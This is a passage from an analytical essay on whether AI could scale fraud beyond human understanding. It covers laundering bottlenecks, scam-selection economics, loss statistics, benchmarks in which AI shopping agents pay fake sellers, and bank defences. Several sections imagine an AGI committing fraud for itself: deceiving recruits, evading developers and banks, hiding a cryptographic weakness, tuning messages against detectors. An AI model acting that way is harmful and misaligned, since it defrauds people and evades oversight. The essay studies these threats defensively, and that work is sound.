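A low rate of AI mentions on a public forum is compatible with very heavy use. Daily use of ChatGPT was normal among the compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked, and a worker who uses it to translate a love letter has no reason to post about it.

The forums also attract particular kinds of criminal. Hughes and colleagues chose to study the open underground rather than serious organised crime, and they suspect that the more professional frauds happen elsewhere. Thomas and colleagues had warned years earlier that researchers see too little of cautious criminals and of groups that do everything themselves. Scam syndicates fit that description well, because they have their own managers, software teams and launderers and so have less need to buy services or seek advice from strangers. A syndicate that had automated its laundering would also have good reason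 to keep it secret.

This weakens the argument from the missing market. A small fraudster who invents a useful tool can earn more by selling copies, but a syndicate may earn more by keeping it from rivals. Hughes and colleagues reply that a breakthrough made outside the forums would probably have spread to them, as earlier methods did. That is plausible for a tool several years old, but less so for a recent one.

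The compound interviews are consistent with the forum evidence on cash-out, however. Insiders described AI being used to contact victims and win their trust, but not to launder money. They said experienced people would keep handling the final stage, including the fake platforms and the laundering. Most of those interviewed were low-level workers who might never have seen how the syndicate moved its money, so the agreement is only suggestive.

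### If the AI can do the rest

All this evidence concerns AI that is good at some tasks and poor at others. An AGI could, by definition, also manage staff, keep accounts, forge invoices and plan how to move money, since these are cognitive tasks. In the formula for the compound, r would then rise with s, and the limit of 7.7 would no longer apply.

This reply is correct about labour, so the 7.7 is a poor guide to the strong claim. It also shows that the strong claim requires more than superhuman conversation, because an AI that was ordinary at everything else would leave most of the bottleneck in place. Even a small share of work left to people would limit the fraud's growth. If an AGI did 98 per cent of the division's work and the last 2 per cent still needed people, the same 300 people could produce at most 50 times as much as before. That would be an enormous fraud, but it would still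 depend on 300 people, any of whom could talk to the police.

Some of the human work exists only because the current workers are human. A syndicate needs guards because its workers want to leave, and cooks because they have to eat. A program needs neither, and it does not need a large building that police can raid. It does still need computers, which belong to somebody.

Other requirements depend little on intelligence. A bank account normally belongs to a person or company with a legal identity, which an AI lacks. The AI would have to use somebody else's name or invent one, and a bank would have to accept it. The bank would still make that decision however intelligent the AI became, although the AI may get better at deceiving it.

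The number of accounts matters at very large scale because it has to grow as fast as the number of payments if banks close each account after a fixed number of fraudulent ones. If that limit were 15, a figure invented for illustration, a swindler who took 150 payments a month would need ten new accounts a month. An AI that took 1.5 million would need 100,000, each in a name that some bank had approved.

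An AI could use fewer accounts by committing fewer, larger frauds. At $1,000 each, those 1.5 million payments come to $1.5 billion. The AI could reach the same total with 1,500 payments of $1 million, which by the same rule would need only 100 accounts. But it would have fewer potential victims, because very few private individuals have a million dollars to send. Both the victim's staff and the bank are also likely to look harder at a payment of that size.

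Cryptocurrency is the most important exception to the need for a bank. Software can hold it without anyone's approval, and fraudsters already use it widely. But most victims keep their savings in a bank and must move them out to buy cryptocurrency, so a bank usually has one chance to refuse the transfer. The thief must then find something to buy with the cryptocurrency.

An AI acting for itself might find cashing out easier than a human criminal does. A syndicate boss wants houses and cars, which he generally has to pay for in ordinary money. An AI might want little besides computing power, and it could skip much of the cash-out if enough sellers accepted cryptocurrency without asking who was buying. Renting a few servers this way would be easier than renting a whole data centre, because a company that sells computing power on that scale has strong reasons to find out who its customer is.

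The AI could also pay people to lend their names, sign contracts or collect cash, or deceive them into doing so. An AI that can win a lonely investor's trust through conversation could presumably recruit someone who needs a few hundred dollars the same way. This is the best argument that better conversation does speed up the later stages, if only indirectly.

An accomplice who controls an account can keep everything in it, a risk that victims don't pose even when they become suspicious and stop paying. Criminals already have this problem with one another. Thomas and colleagues describe underground markets that rely on trusted reviewers to expose cheats. They also describe police officers who posed as approved members and in some cases took over whole forums. An AI that recruited thousands of people would need to watch all of them, and it could not threaten them in person as a syndicate can.

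A human gang that uses AI starts with some of these problems solved, because its members have names, relatives and local contacts, and it may already have a launderer. That makes premise 4 more plausible for the weak claim at the scale of a single gang. But cheaper conversation across all gangs would send many more of them to the same launderers, who could then charge higher fees. Higher fees would draw more people into laundering, but capacity would grow only as fast as the newcomers could open accounts that banks would not close.

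## The supply of victims and money

Even a fraudster with unlimited bank accounts needs people to pay into them. Premise 5 is that neither these people nor their money will run short. Most people would never fall for any given scam, and a fraudster usually can't tell who would until he has spent time talking to them. He can therefore run short of victims worth the time it takes to find them long before the world runs short of money.

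### One victim in a thousand

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, reduces the search for victims to simple arithmetic. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, imagines a population of N people that contains M viable victims of a particular scam, so the share of viable victims is d = M/N. An attempt on a viable victim brings in a net gain of G. An attempt on anyone else wastes C, the cost of the scammer's effort. If he tries everyone, his average profit per person is

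dG − (1 − d)C

Trying everyone is therefore profitable only if dG > (1 − d)C, or equivalently, if d > C ÷ (G + C).

Suppose one person in a thousand is viable and each viable victim yields $2,000. The expected gain per person tried, dG, is then $2. If a wasted conversation costs $20 of a worker's time, the expected cost of wasted conversations per person, (1 − d)C, is $19.98, so the scammer loses about $18 per person. If an AI holds the conversation for 2.5 cents, the scammer gains about $1.98 per person.

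The 2.5 cents is the cost per payment in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), where AI models played both sides of short marketplace chats. Each chat cost less, about 1.5 cents, because not every chat ended in a payment. Weeks of romance-baiting would cost much more. But in this example, trying everyone is profitable as long as a wasted attempt costs less than about $2, or 80 times 2.5 cents, and a successful romance-baiting scam usually brings in far more than $2,000.

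At $20 a conversation, the scammer has to be selective. In Herley's model, the scammer scores each person on whatever he can observe and tries only those above a cut-off. One of Herley's example scoring methods ranks a random viable victim above a random non-viable person nine times out of ten. The table applies that method to a million people, 1,000 of them viable, and uses the cut-off that earns the most.

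| Cost of a wasted attempt | Whom the scammer tries | Viable victims reached | Other people tried | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Everyone | 1,000 | 999,000 | −$17,980,000 |
| $20 | The best-scoring 1.5% | 358 | about 14,800 | about $420,000 |
| 2.5 cents | Everyone | 1,000 | 999,000 | about $1,975,000 |

Filtering makes the $20 scam profitable, but the scammer misses nearly two-thirds of the viable victims because finding them would cost too much. AI cuts the cost of conversation by a factor of 800, which lets him reach them all. He still finds only 2.8 times as many victims, because the population contains only 1,000 viable ones.

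Cheaper conversations matter much more for scams that hardly anyone would fall for. If one person in 100,000 is viable, a country of 200 million people contains 2,000 viable victims. With the same score, the most profitable strategy reaches about four of them and earns almost nothing when each conversation costs $20. When each costs 2.5 cents, it reaches nearly 1,600 and earns more than $2 million.

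Herley used the model to explain why so many emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune mention Nigeria, which many people associate with this scam. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes work. An absurd story puts off everyone except the most credulous, so the scammer spends his time on people who might pay. In one online collection of scam emails, 51 per cent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 per cent mentioned other West African countries.

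Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Beginners might use the Nigerian story because it takes little effort and has worked before. The objection to his account of the emails is fair, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of wasted conversations.

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied Herley's argument to language models a few months after the release of ChatGPT. They wrote that the labour of persuading the people who replied had limited scams, and that chatbots were about to change this. They also expected more people to become viable victims, because a subtle and flexible scammer can fool people who would dismiss a Nigerian prince email. In the model, chatbots would therefore raise d as well as lower C. If d rose from one in a thousand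 to three in a thousand, the scammer's takings would triple again.

In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar makes a similar point about people who feel safe because they would never fall for the Nigerian scam. Criminals could always have run a more elaborate con on them, such as a fake job offer with several rounds of interviews, but it cost too much to be worth trying on ordinary people.

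C also includes costs beyond the conversation itself. Herley suggested that defenders could add decoys, which look like promising victims but never pay. At 2.5 cents a chat, the wasted time costs the scammer little, but a decoy may also get him to reveal an account that a bank then closes. Suppose one conversation in 200 is with a decoy, and each decoy costs him an account worth $500. These invented figures add $2.50 to the average cost of a conversation, which is enough to make trying everyone unprofitable again. In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) simulated scammers and decoys that were all AI agents, and found that the scammers lost money once decoys were common enough.

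People also fall for different scams, which protects them as long as conversations are expensive for scammers. Herley imagines 10,000 different scams, each of which would work on one person in 10,000. Everyone could then be vulnerable to some scam, yet scammers who have to be selective would profit most by defrauding fewer than 1 per cent of the population. At 2.5 cents a conversation, each scam would be profitable even if the scammer tried it on everybody, because one success in 10,000 at $2,000 brings in 20 cents a person. But if every scammer did this, each person would be approached 10,000 times and would stop answering strangers long before hearing every scam.

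### Too many people fishing

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) describes how fraudsters can reduce their own takings. It compares phishing to fishing at sea, where anyone may join in and nobody owns the fish. The money within phishers' reach is a limited pool that refills as people earn, save and open accounts. Each theft shrinks the pool, often by more than the sum stolen, because victims guard their remaining money more carefully. As phishers put in more effort, their total takings rise to a peak. Beyond that point, the pool is so depleted that extra effort reduces the total.

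Phishers would all be better off if everyone held back, but none gains by doing so alone. Newcomers keep arriving until the average phisher earns no more, after costs, than he could in another job. A cheaper method helps only those who adopt it early, since it soon attracts more effort and further depletes the pool of victims and money. Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* quotes Herley's summary that automation lowers the barrier to entry and, as a result, the return. If he is right, AI could reduce total losses by making fraud easier to commit.

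The table illustrates this with an invented curve with the shape Herley and Florêncio describe. Yearly takings, in billions of dollars, are E × (100 − E) ÷ 100, where E is total effort on a scale from 0 to 100. They peak at $25 billion when E is 50. Competing fraudsters add effort until their costs equal their takings, whereas a sole owner stops at the most profitable level.

| Cost of one unit of effort | Competitors' effort | Competitors' takings | Sole owner's effort | Sole owner's takings |
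|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 60 | $24.0 billion | 30 | $21.0 billion |
| $100 million | 90 | $9.0 billion | 45 | $24.8 billion |
| $10 million | 99 | $1.0 billion | 49.5 | $25.0 billion |

As effort gets cheaper, the competitors' takings collapse, while the sole owner's takings approach the peak and stay there.

This objection applies directly to the weak claim, which involves many rival gangs. But losses since 2008 give the objection little support. In that year, Herley and Florêncio estimated US phishing losses at about $61 million a year and thought they were probably falling. Reported American losses to online crime of all kinds have since passed $20 billion, while fraud has kept getting cheaper to commit.

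These two figures measure different things, because stealing passwords accounts for only part of today's fraud. Fraudsters may have moved to new scams, such as fake cryptocurrency investments, as older ones yielded less. The 2008 argument also depends on anyone being able to join in, but very few people can set up a guarded compound with its own launderers. If AI lets small gangs operate without a compound, romance-baiting could become as crowded as phishing. Older scams also do some damage to new ones. If most friendly messages from strangers came from scammers, many people would ignore all of them.

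The objection is weaker if a single AI runs all the fraud. That AI would lose all the income that disappears when people become wary, so it would have a reason to limit its effort, as the sole owner of a fishery leaves enough fish to breed. Herley and Florêncio likewise argue that a single decision-maker would never go beyond the effort that brings in the most money. The AI could also approach each person once, with the scam most likely to work, whereas a hundred rival gangs would all target the same people.

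But a sole owner has to keep others out, and human criminals and other AIs would go on defrauding the same people and could take whatever the AI left for later. The AI would also do better to take everything it could at once, rather than hold back, if it expected its developers or the banks to stop it within a month. In the table, even a monopolist with years to operate could take at most $25 billion a year, unless it found new money or made more people viable.

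### How large losses could become

Nobody knows how much money fraud takes worldwide. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) surveys tens of thousands of people each year. In 2024, its *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* put global losses at $1.03 trillion. Its *Global Anti-Scam Alliance Policy Agenda 2026* gives $442 billion across 42 countries for the following year's survey. Losses can hardly have halved in a year, so the gap mainly shows how rough these estimates are.

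The survey's methods became stricter in 2026. As GASA's *Measuring What Matters* explains, people who report large losses now have to confirm them, and the analysts usually discard any loss greater than the household's annual income. GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2026) found that 9 per cent of adults had lost money in the past 12 months. The figure was 23 per cent the year before, but the two are not comparable because the method changed. The samples of victims can also be small. The estimate for France, about €4.6 billion, is based on answers from 129 people.

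The number of people is one limit on how much fraudsters can steal. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) estimates that there were 15 million victims, or 6 per cent of American adults. Dividing the $68 billion among them gives an average loss of about $4,500. If every American adult lost that much each year, the annual total would be $1.1 trillion, nearly 17 times the 2025 figure. Fraudsters could then increase their takings only by stealing more from each person.

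The amount of money sets a higher limit. Losses Americans reported to the FBI grew by 26 per cent in 2025, a rate that doubles them every three years. The table shows how long worldwide losses could keep growing from $442 billion, both at that rate and if AI made them double every year. It assumes that world output is about $120 trillion a year and that all households together hold about $500 trillion in wealth. An error of a fifth in either figure would change the result at 26 per cent growth by about a year at most.

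| Yearly losses reach | Amount | Years at 26% growth | Years if losses double annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of world output | $1.2 trillion | 4 | 1.4 |
| 5% of world output | $6 trillion | 11 | 3.8 |
| All of world output | $120 trillion | 24 | 8.1 |
| All household wealth | $500 trillion | 30 | 10.1 |

If world output and household wealth both grow by 5 per cent a year, fraud losses that rise by 26 per cent a year would equal all of world output in 31 years and all household wealth in 39. AGI might make the economy grow much faster, which would raise these limits on losses further.

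In practice, growth at 26 per cent would have to stop much sooner. People spend most of what they earn on food, housing and other necessities. Much of their wealth is in homes and pensions, which take time to turn into cash, usually through a lawyer or fund manager who might ask questions. If losses reached 5 per cent of world output, almost everyone would know several victims, and people would be unlikely to stay as trusting as they are now.

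These limits are not quite absolute, because fraud moves money without destroying it. A fraudster spends what he steals, someone else earns it, and another fraudster can steal it, so yearly losses could in theory exceed yearly output. The household figure also leaves out government budgets, which fraudsters already target. But fraudsters' wealth at any moment can't exceed the world's total wealth.

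Premise 5 is false if it means that victims and money are unlimited, but the limits still leave room for much more fraud. Losses could grow nearly fourteenfold from $442 billion before they reached 5 per cent of world output, and the weak claim requires far less than that. People would probably stop trusting strangers before the money ran out.

### Victims that are programs

Some people now let AI agents shop and pay for them. These agents could add to the supply of victims because they may pay fake shops, though romance scams wouldn't work on them.

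Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 363 scam websites for *ScamWorld*, most of them based on real ones that victims or authorities had reported. They gave AI agents ordinary errands on these sites, such as booking a rental. Depending on the model, agents completed the payment or other harmful step on 11 to 35 per cent of the sites. Agents did so in 28 per cent of payment scams but only 2 per cent of scams that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

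The agents mostly failed on scams they were able to recognise. When the researchers asked them directly whether a site was a scam, they identified 97 per cent of the scam sites. In 45 per cent of the cases where an agent went ahead, it had first mentioned a specific risk. Agents often treated the user's request as permission to accept whatever terms the site imposed. In one case an agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner and then paid it, although the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent.

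The experiment had no human comparison, so it can't show whether agents are easier to cheat than their owners. Wu and colleagues also made every site display a warning sign before the final step, which many real scams don't. Most of the six models were fast, inexpensive versions, and stronger models may do better.

The best evidence on stronger models comes from *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), which gave 12 models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The researchers' company runs the service that connected the models to the test. Nine of the 12 models fell for at least one trap. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 26 tasks designed around such traps, while GPT-6 Luna succeeded on only two. When sellers asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine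 times.

This consistency could remove the protection that people get from being different from one another. A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on most of the others, so d could be close to 1 among agents running on that model. A scammer can also buy access to the same model and practise on it in private. That practice is more likely to carry over to real targets than practice on a simulated pensioner, because the copy is nearly identical to the agent being targeted.

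The same uniformity helps the defenders, because a developer can fix the weakness in every copy. Even a crude fix can help a lot. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request as a reminder that some websites may be scams, and the share of scams that succeeded against three of the models fell by 24 percentage points. The agents also completed 3 per cent fewer of their errands on honest sites.

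Fraud against agents may consist largely of very small sums. Srivastava and Paul, whose company develops fraud detection for agents, measured a median agent payment of 0.7 cents (*Agentic Commerce Bench*, 2026). Having a person check such a payment would cost 143 times as much as the payment. A scammer who spent 2.5 cents on a conversation to obtain each payment would lose money even if he succeeded every time, so he would do better to post an inflated price and wait for agents to pay it. But he would need about 143 billion payments of that size to take $1 billion.

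Agents give fraudsters more targets but no more wealth to steal, because agents have no savings. They help fraudsters most when a careful person who would never have sent money to a stranger relies on an agent that will. The owner's loss is then limited to what the agent can spend, so someone who gives an agent access to $50 can lose at most $50 through it, however easy the agent is to fool.

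## Whether defenders keep pace

Premise 6, that defenders do not keep pace with fraudsters, is easier to believe about detection than about barriers. Detection, such as a spam filter, works only if it recognises the fraud, but barriers stop, slow or limit payments whether or not anyone has noticed it. For example, a $50 spending limit on an AI agent protects its owner even if the agent is easily fooled.

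A rental website can use detection against scams by looking for suspicious wording in adverts. It can also use barriers, such as requiring proof that the advertiser owns the flat or holding the tenant's deposit until she has the keys. A swindler can use a chatbot to write a more convincing advert, but the chatbot can't change the name on the title deeds.

Suppose detection catches 60 of every 100 fraudulent payments and barriers stop half of the other 40, so 20 get through. If AI makes fraudsters so convincing that detection catches only 10, barriers still stop half of the remaining 90, and 45 get through. Losses more than double, but even if detection caught none, barriers would still stop 50 of the 100 payments.

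Real barriers are less solid than that, because a fraudster can persuade the victim to help him past them.

| Defence | How it works | What a more persuasive fraudster gains |
|---|---|---|
| Message filter | Looks for signs of fraud in the wording | A lot, because a message that seems harmless contains nothing to find |
| Trained bank staff | Question customers about unusual payments | A lot, if the customer trusts him more than the bank |
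| Confirmation through a second channel | An employee phones the boss on a known number before paying | Something, if he can talk the employee out of phoning |
| Payment delay | The bank holds the money for hours or days | Something, if the victim stays convinced for that long |
| Proof of identity | A bank or website checks who is opening an account or selling goods | Little, unless he can also deceive whoever checks |
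| Refund duty | The bank has to repay the victim | Nothing directly, since the bank loses money however good the lie was |

### Friendly messages and odd payments

Romance-baiting is especially hard for filters to catch because the messages are merely friendly for weeks. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations through three moderation tools that AI companies offer to developers. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, which covered only first contact and trust-building. None of the tools correctly detected any of them. The tools flagged some, up to 18.8 per cent in the case of OpenAI's tool, but always because of a harmless message, such as a teasing remark misclassified as harassment.

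The result is weak evidence about purpose-built scam detectors. Two of the tools look mainly for abusive language, and they also missed every fake tax demand and overpayment scam in the test. The third, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6 per cent of the tax scams, which contain threats. All three judged one message at a time, and a filter that treated friendliness as a warning sign would flag many messages between real couples. Gressel and colleagues recommend following the whole conversation and looking for signs such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of money. A good language model could probably do that, but only where it can read the messages, and scammers encourage promising victims to move to encrypted apps.

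Bank staff sometimes notice signs of fraud that software can't. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade association, describes a branch employee who called the police about two customers. They had paid £16,000 for guttering work and returned to pay another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in their van. Calls of this kind saved customers £58.8 million in 2025. But an AI committing fraud wouldn't need to be near a branch, and customers who pay by phone don't meet branch staff.

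Banks can also look for fraud in the payments rather than the conversation. A new account that receives money from thirty strangers in a week looks odd no matter how persuasive the scammer was. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, two companies that sell fraud detection describe AI that combines data pooled by many banks with signs of how customers use their accounts.

British banks say they stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, meaning payments the account holder never approved, such as purchases with stolen card details. The amounts stopped and lost in the first half of 2026, given in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), work out to the same rate, so better AI for criminals has not yet lowered it. Fraud by persuasion is harder to stop, because the deceived customer makes the payment herself, from her own phone and with the correct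 password.

### What British banks could and couldn't stop

British banks call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, and UK Finance divides it by whom the victim meant to pay. In a redirection scam, the victim means to pay someone legitimate, such as her solicitor, but a criminal has given her different account details. In a malicious payee scam, she pays the person or company she intended to, but that payee is a fraudster.

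When a customer sets up a payment, her bank can compare the name she types with the name on the account. This check may expose someone posing as her solicitor, but it does not protect a customer who believes in a fake investment firm and types its name correctly. Losses to redirection scams, in which criminals divert a payment meant for someone else, fell to about £139 million in 2025. That was less than a quarter of all authorised push payment (APP) losses, compared with more than half in 2020. Losses to malicious payees, whom victims intend to pay but who deceive them about what the payment is for, rose by 35 per cent to £437 million, with record losses to investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams.

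One would expect this split if a barrier worked and fraudsters moved to scams it did not cover. It doesn't prove that this happened, because banks also added warnings and educated customers over the same years, and some of the investment losses recorded in 2025 came from older frauds.

Persuasion can weaken a security check without making it useless. Banks send customers one-time passcodes to confirm payments, and criminals now talk people into revealing the codes. Yet the average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, partly because of such checks, while the number of cases reached a record.

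### Making banks pay for fraud

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most consumers who lose money to authorised push payment (APP) fraud on domestic transfers, up to £85,000 a claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a new reason to refuse accounts to criminals.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, estimates that losses were about 21 per cent lower in the first year of the refund duty than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. UK Finance, however, recorded a 19 per cent rise in APP losses in 2025. The figures differ mainly because the two organisations date frauds differently. Suppose a woman pays into a fake fund in March 2024 and her bank settles her claim in June 2025. Frontier Economics dates the loss to March 2024, before the duty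 began, while UK Finance dates it to June 2025.

Frontier's method is better for judging a rule that started on a particular day, but it misses recent victims who don't yet know they are victims. UK Finance (2026) made this objection in its reply, adding that romance scam victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed. Frontier acknowledges that it can't assess the duty's effect on long-running scams.

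Frontier also couldn't compare banks that had the duty with banks that didn't, because the rule applied to all of them at once. It found the largest falls at the firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand, where the duty gave the strongest incentive to improve. That supports its conclusion, although unusually bad figures also tend to improve on their own. Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* lists name checks and the law on payment delays as outside its scope, so these could explain some of the fall.

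More recent figures suggest that any improvement was temporary or limited to part of the problem. Business Quarter reports that APP losses rose by 22 per cent from a year earlier to £316 million in the first half of 2026, and cases rose by 25 per cent. About 69 per cent of the cases were purchase scams. Buyers usually notice fairly soon that their goods haven't arrived, so late reports of old frauds can't explain much of this growth. Some of it may come from fraudulent transfers that the refund duty doesn't cover, such as those sent abroad or between accounts at the same bank. The consumer group Which? points to sharp increases in both in 2025.

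One fear was that refunds would make people careless and so leave more of them open to fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence of this, though firms now refund 97 per cent of claims within the rules. This may be because most consumers don't know about the duty to refund. Only 24 per cent do, according to survey evidence cited by Frontier.

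### Three countries during the spread of AI

Britain is less encouraging than Australia and Singapore, which have also tried hard to reduce scams. The Australian peak comes from Capital Brief's *Australians reported nearly $2.2b in scam losses in 2025*, and the quarterly figure from the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down*. Singapore's annual figures come from the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, and its latest figure from Xinhua's *Singapore scam, cybercrime cases fall 17.9 pct in H1* (2026). The three countries count different things, so only the trends are comparable.

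| Country | Starting point | 2025 | Latest figure, compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (APP fraud) | £485m in 2022 | £576m | £316m in January–June 2026, up 22% |
| Australia (reported scams) | A$3.1bn in 2022 | A$2.18bn | A$76.7m in January–March 2026, down 17% (Scamwatch reports only) |
| Singapore (reported scams) | S$1,112m in 2024 | S$913m | S$411m in January–June 2026, down 18% |

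Australian scam losses fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, while chatbots were spreading, and then rose by 7.8 per cent in 2025. Australia's main anti-scam law, the Scams Prevention Framework, can't explain the fall because Parliament didn't pass it until February 2025. The Financial Rights Legal Centre's *Wrong direction* describes the law as still "gathering dust" when the 2025 figures came out in March 2026.

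Scammers in Australia also seem to have changed their methods. MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting* gives 29,058 reports of scam texts in 2025, down from 77,365 the year before, while losses from online contact rose by 21 per cent. If defenders block scam texts and the senders switch to social media, the text figures improve much more than the total.

Singapore has the clearest fall in fraud. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) credits measures including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation scams, a system for restricting suspects' access to certain services, and software that helps the police disrupt scams earlier. Cases with losses of S$100,000 or more fell 24.5 per cent in the first half of 2026.

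The latest Singapore figure may still rise. ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, but the police now say S$500.2 million. If the 2026 figure rises by the same proportion, it will reach about S$450 million, and the fall will be 10 per cent instead of 18. Singapore's losses were also very high to begin with. Even in 2025 they were roughly S$150 per resident, while Britain lost about £8 per resident to APP fraud.

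Persuasion remained the main problem in Singapore even as scam losses fell. Chua (2026) reports in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* that eight in ten victims handed over the money themselves.

Losses have therefore fallen in some places even as generative AI spread, so rising losses are not inevitable. It is harder to judge whether defenders caused the fall. Fewer victims may have reported their losses, or there may have been fewer very large cases. Gangs may also have turned to other countries, since losses reported to the FBI rose by 26 per cent in 2025. Without AI, losses might have fallen further. Frontier expects that British fraud would have grown without the refund duty, partly because of AI.

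### Scam checkers, decoys and traps

Defenders also use AI outside the banks. UK Finance says sharing intelligence with a large online platform helped it detect 30 per cent more fraudulent adverts. People can also ask a chatbot whether a message looks like a scam. In the earlier test with fake websites, models identified 97 per cent of the scam sites when asked directly, which suggests they can be good at spotting scams.

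How useful such warnings are depends on when people ask. Suppose a chatbot recognises 97 per cent of scams and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest messages. If it checked 10,000 messages of which 100 were scams, it would catch 97 and raise 495 false alarms, so only one warning in six would be right. If people asked only about messages they already doubted, and half of those were scams, 95 per cent of the warnings would be right. But someone who has fallen in love with a scammer has no doubts and so doesn't ask.

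Researchers have also used AI against scammers. Xing, Wang and Yu (2026) describe TokenTrap in *Your Token Is Gone*, a system that gives a suspected scam AI pointless but demanding work. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and each token costs money to process. In 50-round trials, TokenTrap made test systems use 568 to 2,487 times as many tokens as they did without it.

These traps can increase token use by large multiples, but the added cost is small. In one trial, a system of several models used about 250,000 tokens in 15 rounds, which would cost $2.50 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. If one conversation in a hundred ran into such a trap, the average conversation would cost 2.5 cents more. In the earlier example of a scam that works on one person in a thousand and yields $2,000, the fraudster could spend about $2 on each person who didn't fall for it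 and still break even. He could also end conversations that became expensive.

Losing bank accounts would hurt a scammer, and a decoy can help find those accounts. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had an AI pose as a customer and contact 53 suspected sellers of illicit video chats on the messaging service Telegram. Thirty of them carried on the conversation naturally and revealed at least one way to pay them. The conversations lasted a median of three rounds, and the researchers checked every message before sending it. The trial therefore doesn't show that an AI decoy could fool a patient romance scammer without human help.

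### Who gains more from better AI

A comment in UK Finance's *Fraud Report 2026 press release* (2026) refers to "the technological advantage fraudsters currently enjoy". Banks have a motive for stressing this advantage, as they want technology and telecoms companies to share the cost of fraud. But their argument for sharing it has some merit, because 58 per cent of British APP cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms, which do not have to refund victims.

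Defenders have an advantage because they can compare many payments. One strange payment proves little, but banks that pool their records can see that the same account has taken money from 500 people with nothing else in common. Large frauds leave more of these traces than small ones. An AI that defrauded a million people would have to hide a million payments from the companies that record them. Each confirmed case can also help train the software that looks for the next.

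Defenders can also cooperate openly, while criminals can't ask a court for help when a partner cheats them. Singapore Police Force's *Third joint operation by police and cryptocurrency exchanges* (2026) reports that the partners detected more than 130 scam victims. Police can warn victims before they send more money, and courts can freeze accounts.

On the other side, a fraudster needs only one gap. If nine banks reject 99 per cent of fraudulent account applications and a tenth rejects half, the average rejection rate is 94 per cent. But a fraudster who finds the tenth bank will send all his applications there, and half will succeed. AI would make the search quicker. It therefore matters that the British duty charges the receiving bank, because the weakest bank then pays the most.

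Barriers also delay honest people. If banks held every payment to a new recipient for three days, many scams would fail, but so would many urgent and legitimate payments. Banks therefore prefer to hold only payments that look suspicious. A barrier of this kind depends on detection, so a fraudster who makes a payment look normal gets past both.

Institutions also change slowly. By March 2026, Australia's law had gone unused for 13 months. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR has reported for software tasks, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about twelvefold over that period. Fraud doesn't improve as fast as AI does, but criminals may still have dropped a method by the time a parliament writes rules against it.

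None of these arguments settles the general question of whether defenders keep pace. For existing AI, the British and Singaporean figures suggest that determined defenders can reduce particular kinds of fraud, but that fraudsters then move to kinds that are less well defended. This makes premise 6 plausible for the weak claim in many countries, though not all.

### An attacker with the better system

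A criminal who rents or downloads a model will rarely have a better one than the company that built it, and banks can buy good models too. The strong claim, however, is about an AGI that has improved itself beyond any system the defenders have.

Fraud would then be much harder to detect. The AGI could test its messages against copies of the defenders' software until they passed, and forge documents or live video that no available program could tell from real ones. It could also imitate normal customers closely enough to hide many of its payments, but it could not hide complaints from people who had lost their savings.

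Payment limits would hold up better. If a bank lets a customer send no more than £1,000 a day to new recipients, even a fully persuaded victim needs 50 days to lose £50,000. During that time a relative may ask questions, or another victim may report the same account. To go faster, the AGI would have to persuade the bank to lift the limit. Persuading one employee might not be enough if a second has to approve the change independently, so the strong claim requires premise 6 to cover the bank's procedures as well as its software.

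Digital proof of identity can be immune to persuasion, but its security depends on mathematics. A customer's phone can sign a payment with a secret number, called a key, and the bank checks the signature with a matching public key. Forging a signature without the secret key should require a calculation too long for any computer. This is the only barrier against which an AI's skill at mathematics could matter more than its skill at conversation.

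Banks can replace a weakened signature method with a stronger one if they learn about the weakness in time. An AGI that found a weakness and meant to use it for fraud would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

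## What "beyond human comprehension" could mean

Premise 7 is that the resulting fraud would be beyond human understanding. People could mean at least four different things by that, and each needs its own test:

1. There are more cases than people can examine. An instance would be a flow of reports too large for investigators to work through.
2. Events happen too fast to follow. An instance would be a fraud that is over before anyone could react.
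3. Many small frauds belong to one operation, and nobody notices the connection.
4. Nobody could understand the method even when shown it. An instance would be a scheme that still baffled experts who had its full records and years to study them.

### More cases than people can examine

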